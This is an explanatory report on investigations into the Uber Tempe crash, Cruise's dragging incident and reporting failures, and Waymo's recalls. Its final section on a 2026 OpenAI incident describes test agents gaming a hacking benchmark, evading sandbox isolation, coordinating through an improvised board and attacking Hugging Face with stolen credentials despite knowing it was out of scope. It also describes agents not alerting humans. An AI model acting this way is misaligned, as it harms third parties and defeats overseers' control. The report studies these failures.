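The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake unit had no way to prioritize one system's command over the other's if both sent one.

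Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018), citing the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported that Uber had disabled the Volvo's emergency braking for a different reason, to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior". In the final report, concern about unnecessary manoeuvres instead explains the delay in Uber's own software.

Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its emergency braking prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, ran a similar test on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

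The technical conflict was real, but Uber resolved it after the crash by changing its radars' frequency and working with Volvo on which braking command would take priority. When Uber resumed road tests nine months later, Volvo's system stayed on.

### What the operator was supposed to do

Vasquez had to watch the road and the software's driving, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet. Uber banned operators from using hand-held phones while driving. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training and traveled this route 73 times with the software in control.

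Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second operator, who recorded events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, decided that one person could do both jobs, and used the freed staff to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that dropping the second operator removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

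A camera facing the driver's seat recorded where Vasquez looked. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, almost 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap. A streaming service's records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

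Vasquez told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said she had instead been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

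The camera recorded the operator putting a phone in the console before the trip, but the phone was then out of view. The NTSB's conclusion that she was watching the show is therefore only an inference, though a reasonable one. If the lawyers were right, Uber might share some blame for her not watching the road, depending on what it expected operators to do with the messaging program.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin braking in time to stop. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably better than video from the car's forward cameras suggested, so the estimate is more plausible than the video makes it seem. Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before the impact. In a police test, an officer driving the car at 5 mph saw a person standing in for Herzberg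 from 637 feet away. The test shows that darkness did not hide her, but the distance is a poor guide to what a driver at 45 mph would notice, because the officer was driving slowly and looking for a pedestrian.

### The probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also listed five contributing factors.

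| Contributing factor | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks | Uber tested software that could not reliably handle jaywalkers while the Volvo's emergency braking was off. |
| Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators | Uber had cameras in its cars but rarely reviewed the recordings. |
| Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency | It had removed the second operator and had no system to alert an operator who looked away. |
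| Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired | Signs told pedestrians to use the crosswalk, and tests found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. |
| The Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing | The state did not review companies' safety plans before they began testing. |

The board attributed the three factors involving Uber to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the unit had a technical team for system safety but no separate division responsible for the safety of its road tests.

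Uber also had evidence that its human backup was unreliable. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, then retrained nine and dismissed nine. It generally checked recordings only after someone reported a possible violation, so it probably missed other violations. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017.

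Herzberg's part in the collision is less certain. The board concluded that drug use had "possibly" affected her judgement, but could not tell whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake. A decorative brick path on the road's central reservation looked like a walkway, and the city later replaced it with rocks.

Arizona required companies to submit a written statement only if they tested cars with nobody inside. A company with an operator in the car had to do little more than follow ordinary traffic law, so the state was also relying on that operator for safety. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. But when the NTSB published its report 20 months later, any other company could still test in Arizona as Uber had. The board recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test, and that the state have experts review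 their plans for dealing with inattentive operators.

The NTSB also criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, for making safety reports on automated vehicles voluntary and not evaluating them. Only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The board recommended making the reports mandatory, but it did not list the regulator's approach among the factors that contributed to the crash.

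Calling the operator's inattention the probable cause was a judgement about which factor mattered most. Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road, but the Volvo's emergency braking or Uber's later software might also have prevented it. The formal statement of causes covers the software's changing categories and its braking delay only under the phrase "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures", so someone who read only that statement would not learn that the software had failed.

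### The prosecution of Vasquez

The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Her letter did not give the legal reasoning, and she wrote it eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company's safety management. She returned the case to Maricopa County for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

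Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could reduce the felony conviction to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. The prosecutor told the judge, according to NHPR, that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. That was her most important duty, but the NTSB had found that removing the second operator gave her extra work, some of which required looking away from the road.

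The NTSB blamed a mixture of individual, corporate and state failures, but only one person faced criminal charges. These outcomes are compatible, because prosecutors had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime, and poor safety management is not necessarily criminal. Uber also faced consequences, as it settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona operation.

The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it was reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly. Vasquez was supposed to watch the road continuously, and an operator doing so would have had several seconds to respond. Having no time to respond would be a strong defence for an operator whose job was to wait for an alert, because the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

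### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) extends the term to a person who takes the blame for an automated system's behaviour despite having had little control over it. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. Elish first posted the paper in 2016, two years before the Tempe crash.

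Vasquez does not fit the description well, because she had considerable control over the outcome. She could have overridden the software at any time by braking or steering. Nothing blocked her view of Herzberg, and the NTSB found no sign of fatigue or drug use. She knew Uber prohibited phone use. The board called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but it also described her long look away on the earlier lap as deliberate.

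The idea applies better to Uber's decisions that left so much depending on Vasquez. The company had her work alone, disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and programmed its own software to delay hard braking. It also built the software on assumptions about pedestrians that she could not correct. She deserved some of the blame, but the criminal case placed all of it on her, and no one else at Uber faced charges.

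The tactical director in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is a clearer example of a moral crumple zone than the Uber operator, because the director had only seconds to abort and still faced a possible reprimand. The Uber operator would have been in a similar position if the operator had been watching the road but reacted half a second too late.

Punishing Vasquez did nothing to help the next operator stay attentive. Uber's own changes were more useful. The company went back to two people per car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB said these measures only began to address the problem.

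## Robotaxi inquiries: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo since 2025

Uber's car in Tempe had a person in the driver's seat. Robotaxis carry passengers with that seat empty, so their operators rely on software and on remote staff who can respond to requests sent by the car. US investigators have looked closely at Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the collision and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told officials. It filed both reports with a California regulator in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024).

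Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and the public version of its report blacks out much of the technical detail. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2024) noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Exponent's criticisms of its client's software are therefore more persuasive than its conclusions in Cruise's favour.

### The impact

The pedestrian entered a crosswalk at about 9:29 p.m. against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and then fled.

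| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 before | 17.6 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian and carries her on its bonnet and roof. |
| 1.17 before | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan. |
| 0.78 before | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. |
| 0.25 before | 19.1 | The Cruise software begins to brake and steer. |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her. |
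| 0.23 after | | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 after | 0 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second. |
| 1.83 after | | The car starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph. |
| 5.8 after | | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers an immediate stop. |
| 8.8 after | 0 | The car stops for good. |

The software tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either path would cross the Cruise car's path. It did not account for where a collision might throw her, and Exponent listed this omission as a contributing factor.

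Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It allowed two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over one second to brake. The total was at least 3.1 seconds, and only 2.9 were available.

A computer can react faster than that. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her if the software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, or within 2.1 seconds of the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argues that the car had several possible ways to avoid the impact.

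### The pull-over

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how severe it was and chose a response. The car made an emergency stop if the collision was severe, but after a milder one it moved to the outermost lane before stopping, to avoid blocking traffic. Engineers call this kind of safe stopped state a minimal risk condition.

The software used its tracking data from the moment before impact to work out which side of the car had been hit. At that point the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The front bumper had hit her, but the software recorded a side impact and so chose the milder response. The car could still have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane and the software rejected the position.

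The software's critical error was about where the woman was, whereas in Tempe the cause had been misclassification. The software recognized her as a pedestrian only intermittently, but Exponent found that this did not affect the response, because after a collision the software treated everything except vehicles as it would a pedestrian.

One of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

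*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes the pull-over as a safety feature that went wrong because the car did not detect the person beneath it. Clearing the lane makes sense because a stationary car can cause another crash. But blocking traffic for a few minutes usually does far less harm than driving over someone, so the software should have required strong evidence that nobody was there before moving the car. Koopman suggests that after hitting a pedestrian, a car should wait for a remote worker's confirmation before it moves.

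A Waymo car did roughly that in January 2026, after it hit a child who had run out between cars near a school. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, as reported by the Santa Monica Daily Press, the car stopped in its lane, a remote worker called 911, and the car later moved to the kerb on the worker's instruction.

### What Cruise told officials

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but no regulators. It found that a Cruise engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 a.m. on 3 October. More than 100 employees knew before the company briefed officials later that day.

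Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. They planned to show officials a 45-second video of the whole event and answer questions, but not to describe the dragging unless somebody asked.

| Recipient | What Cruise provided | Did it reveal the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman | No |
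| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video and a discussion, according to Cruise employees | Yes |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), at a meeting on 3 October | The full video, according to Cruise employees. The DMV said it saw only part. | Disputed |
| The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), at a meeting on 3 October | A video that cut out before the car moved again | No |
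| NHTSA, 1:40 p.m. the same day | A copy of the full video | Yes |
| NHTSA, 2:37 p.m. the same day | The required one-day written report | No |
| NHTSA, 10 October | A ten-day report stating that there were no updates | No |
| NHTSA, the following month | A 30-day report | Yes |

At the NHTSA meeting, someone remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move a car with a pedestrian underneath. Nobody from Cruise said that its car had done that. Soon afterwards, a Cruise lawyer who had attended told a colleague that the video had "cut out before the vehicle started moving again".

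NHTSA's instructions for the one-day report asked for "post-crash details". The paralegal who wrote the draft said he did not know about the dragging. He sent it for approval to managers, including the lawyer who had noticed the gap in the video, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. The paralegal then filed the ten-day report without a lawyer's review.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It said the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees intended to mislead anyone. It could not determine conclusively which video the DMV had seen.

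The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise later recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, NHTSA's position was that Cruise's first two reports omitted material information about what the car did after the crash. Under a consent order with NHTSA, Cruise paid a $1.5 million civil penalty. It also identified and amended four incomplete crash reports, which suggests that the reporting problem was not limited to one morning's confusion.

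The Justice Department went further than Quinn Emanuel. In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine and three years of supervised compliance. Prosecutors could revive the charge during that period if Cruise broke the agreement.

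A company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the agreement does not prove what any individual intended. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video, which is good evidence that it did not plan to hide the dragging from the agency altogether. But an hour later it filed the incomplete one-day report, which it left uncorrected for weeks. Outsiders face a similar difficulty in judging intent when AI companies choose what to disclose about their own agents.

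### Waymo and stopped school buses

The Waymo inquiries are less advanced. Federal investigators have not yet determined the causes, and much of the published explanation comes from Waymo's own recall reports.

NHTSA opened an evaluation in October 2025, after a Waymo car in Georgia drove around a stopped school bus. According to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official, Austin's school district then sent Waymo a letter documenting 19 violations of the Texas law that requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when buses usually picked up and dropped off children. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo refused, saying that a software update had already made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

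Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its software included a rule against obstructing "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. In September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a release that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on. As with Cruise's pull-over, a rule about keeping out of the way took precedence over staying still. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions. It finished updating the cars on 17 November.

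But the violations continued. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

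These facts are preliminary, and the board has not determined the probable cause, but they suggest a different failure from the one in the recall report because the car stayed stopped until a person gave it a wrong answer. Investigators still need to establish what the remote worker could see and why the software let that answer override its decision to stop. They are also examining a later case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

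In November 2026 NHTSA opened a separate query into whether the recall had worked. Reuters reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. St-Pierre writes in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

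NHTSA's count shows that violations continued after the update, but the update may still have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, so a longer period afterwards could contain more incidents even at a lower rate.

### Closed freeways

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a different problem, in which cars drove into construction zones. In April 2026 six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May seven more, in the San Francisco Bay Area, drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

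On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles. The DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard and noted that they had continued despite the earlier corrections. Waymo complied and also paused freeway rides in its other cities.

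The DMV has ruled on the danger, but its order does not establish why the software failed again. The restriction will remain until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

### Incidents and miles driven

Waymo's cars drive so much that even rare mistakes produce many incidents. By July 2025 they had driven more than 100 million miles, according to NHTSA. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes a Waymo spokesperson who claimed the cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, or about 92% fewer. Waymo benefits from a favorable comparison, but its cars have driven enough miles to make a meaningful one. Cruise, by contrast, said its 2023 collision was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, and one event is too few to estimate a reliable rate.

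Crash figures do not measure how well Waymo's cars behave around school buses, because illegally passing a bus without hitting anyone does not count as a crash. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in late 2025. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or roughly 14 million miles, which is about one per 1.2 million miles. That rate does not show how often the cars fail to stop for a school bus when they meet one, because most of those miles involved no school bus. A fair comparison with human drivers would need to count how often each group met a stopped bus and how often they passed it illegally.

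A low overall crash rate can also hide a serious danger in one setting. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but Waymo's cars share software, and seven of them drove into construction lanes on the same day. The DMV's order restricted only freeway driving, so Waymo's service on city streets continued.

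## OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had given each agent its own sandbox, a computer environment meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate anyway, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

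OpenAI let two staff members from METR, an independent AI evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents organised themselves and what they were trying to gain. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI had trained the models, so the only account of the training is OpenAI's.

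### The test and its impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task requires the agent to use a specified flaw in a piece of software to break in and retrieve a flag. Agents were told to use only that flaw and that any other approach would fail. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability.

Many of the tasks had no solution. A flaw in a program doesn't always give an attacker a way in, and it can be hard to tell in advance whether it will. One agent concluded that its task was hopeless because the program discarded the output that the flaw affected. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw, though such tasks were included unintentionally.

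OpenAI wrote in its own technical report that its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. That is at least 71 fewer than the 269 to 359 tasks estimated to be impossible. The estimate may be too high, but OpenAI's scoring did not check which flaw an agent had used, so its models may have "solved" some impossible tasks by other means.

Those 198 tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is good evidence that being stuck led agents to seek help, although it doesn't distinguish impossible tasks from very hard ones. OpenAI also found that its models rarely gave up, and that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to take part.

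### The sequence from 7 to 13 July

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this round of tests. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. All of them could install software from the same internal service. Some noticed traces of other agents there and began leaving messages.

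| Date (UTC) | Events |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests after a security incident. |
| 8 July | By about 17:00, some agents are exchanging messages. At about 23:00, an agent with an impossible task starts what becomes the main message board. |
| 9 July | Agents confirm that they can work out the correct flags without completing the tasks. One with a large budget starts assigning work to others. |
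| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and posts them to the board. |
| 11 July | Agents extract data from a Hugging Face server at about 04:40. At about 16:00 they start running their own commands on its servers. |
| 12 July | At about 01:30, a large fraction of the agents stop running at once, including the attack's main coordinators. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents. |

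By OpenAI's count, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody has explained why so many agents stopped on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs, because the agents had not expected to run out of budget at the same time. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack when the agents stopped.

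Participation in the attack rose quickly, from about 20% of the agents on the board when one of them first extracted data from Hugging Face to more than 90% later. That figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board. Even if the total was only 20,000, the 1,200 that used it made up 6%. The investigators' transcripts came almost entirely from these agents, so they show how agents behaved after finding the board, but not why the rest never used it or what they would have done if they had.

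### Why they attacked

The evidence for the agents' goals is their chains of thought. Chains of thought can be incomplete, but these contained unusually explicit statements about cheating.

According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents had a general way to produce correct flags within four hours. They could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they thought the scorer would notice.

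OpenAI had not implemented that check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. They were looking there for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked.

The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could give several reasons.

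| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out work assigned by another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program it had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

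About 60 of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully and found the two motives hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help, but hoped to find something interesting and share it.

OpenAI instead says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. That could be true of an agent with a hard but solvable task, but it makes less sense for the many agents that were already confident their task had no solution. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face also softened its early wording about answer keys. The investigators' explanation is better supported, but 89 of the 100 agents also showed interest in solutions or records, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

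Keeping answers off the internet would remove one reason to attack, but it would do little about agents trying to learn how the scorer worked. It is also unclear whether implementing the missing check would have helped, because these agents already thought it existed and looked for ways to deceive it.

### Requests from other agents

The agent that started the board was running short of budget, so it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more budget left. The newcomer became the main coordinator of the cheating projects. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the total on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents took over as coordinators once the attack on Hugging Face began.

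The agents also developed rules under which an agent could claim a piece of shared work, or post "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop others from acting. The rules worked inconsistently. One agent announced a risky step and said it would go ahead unless somebody objected, then waited only about 40 seconds.

None of the agents had the authority to approve an attack on a real company, so they could not give one another permission for one. Yet many treated the board as if it could permit or forbid actions. One obtained credentials for a cloud computing service, noted that nobody had posted a hold, and inferred that it was free to see what the credentials gave access to. Another proposed on the board to email a researcher and ask for access to a dataset. A fellow agent vetoed this as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to gain access, and the agent that had proposed it complied. The veto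 prevented one kind of harm, but the agents sent these messages during a hacking campaign organised through the board.

Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. Coordinators recruited agents for experiments that could end their runs or ruin their tasks, and sometimes pressed them to keep a promise to volunteer. One recruited agent reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." The agents that made these sacrifices often had little to lose, because they were nearly out of budget or believed the scorer would fail them anyway. But one agent cancelled its experiment minutes before submitting, after deciding that the risk to its own task outweighed what the others might learn.

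OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. One of its researchers suggested to the investigators that this training might explain why agents followed requests from strangers, but pursuing the idea was outside the investigators' remit.

The effect of the requests is also hard to determine. Only 25 of the 100 classified agents joined because of an assignment. The agents ran on the same one or two models and faced similar tasks, so many might have made the same choice independently. For the same reason, their agreement was poor evidence that an action was acceptable, as with the two Patriot batteries in 2003.

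### Recognising the limits

The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In other tests that year, some Claude models mistook real targets for part of the exercise, but these agents did not make that mistake about Hugging Face.

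A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and declined to take part. Another decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. The investigators concluded that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did. Their finding that agents recognised the limits comes from samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, which are enough to show that such reasoning occurred across different agents but too few to estimate reliably how often it did.

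A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it and did not look for one. One agent that found an exposed private key called for urgent containment, but sent the message to the board.

This failure to stay within scope does not depend on the agent misclassifying its target. Clearer labels on real systems would have done little to stop an agent that already knew Hugging Face was real and off limits. A reporting channel might have helped the few agents that considered using one, but the investigators could not test this.

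### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators planned a two-day visit to OpenAI, which then invited them back twice. The three visits took place between 29 July and 16 August and totalled six days. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The investigators' evidence improved greatly between visits. They first had about 80 transcripts, then about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, they realised that most of the activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI later estimated that the 285 transcripts contained about 30% of the activity. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

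The final evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators sampled 100 messages and traced 99 of them, with varying certainty, to agents in their set. They estimate they had a little over 90% of the board's activity for the week. If the inquiry had ended after two days, its sample would have been far less representative.

Three people could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, but they made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for one chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

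GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used for the analysis, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a misleading description, and the first analysis did not clearly identify this as deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, accepted the board's authority much as the attackers had. It suggested that the first analysis might have overstated the concern, partly because the board had approved the submission.

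The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. They checked selected passages themselves, so the quotations and the main sequence of events are more dependable than the classifications of motive. A second reading by an unrelated model would have been useful.

They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. As a result, they could not resample the transcripts to test, for example, whether an agent would still have joined if its task had been solvable or if no other agent had asked for help. The impossible tasks and the influence of other agents therefore remain plausible contributing factors that nobody has tested by experiment.

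### What lay outside the remit

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from its final week. The agreement limited the investigators to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and let OpenAI redact non-public information. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response, its planned fixes or the full extent of the damage. They also did not examine the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

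The most important omission was an account of how training had produced the behaviour. METR had argued for investigations into whether specific training runs had reinforced such behaviour and whether a developer's fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepted that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

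OpenAI's report offers an explanation based on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely to happen again. Some of OpenAI's training tasks were accidentally impossible, or could be completed only by breaking the intended limits. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied the answer and received a reward.

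Agents also learned to contact one another. In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a shared service asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began adding their own. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model. It found that unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind had risen sharply, and attempts to probe systems outside the task had also increased.

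This fits the behaviour in July closely. But a rising trend does not establish the cause, because the model was presumably also becoming more capable. OpenAI doesn't report training a comparison model without the rewarded cheating, and no one outside OpenAI has published a check of its analysis.

After the incident, OpenAI found in preliminary tests that a model's tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. This is encouraging evidence that an agent's setup affects its behavior. The tests don't show which part of the setup made the difference, or whether the effect would last for days among hundreds of agents encouraging one another.

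### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's own chronology makes it hard to accept the company's claim that the incident resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were again using an improvised board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

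A week later, the agents' activity crashed the shared software service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, so they rebuilt it and closed the vulnerability. The leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the message board, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The repairs had closed one route, but the agents still tended to look for others, and they had reached the internet again by just after midnight.

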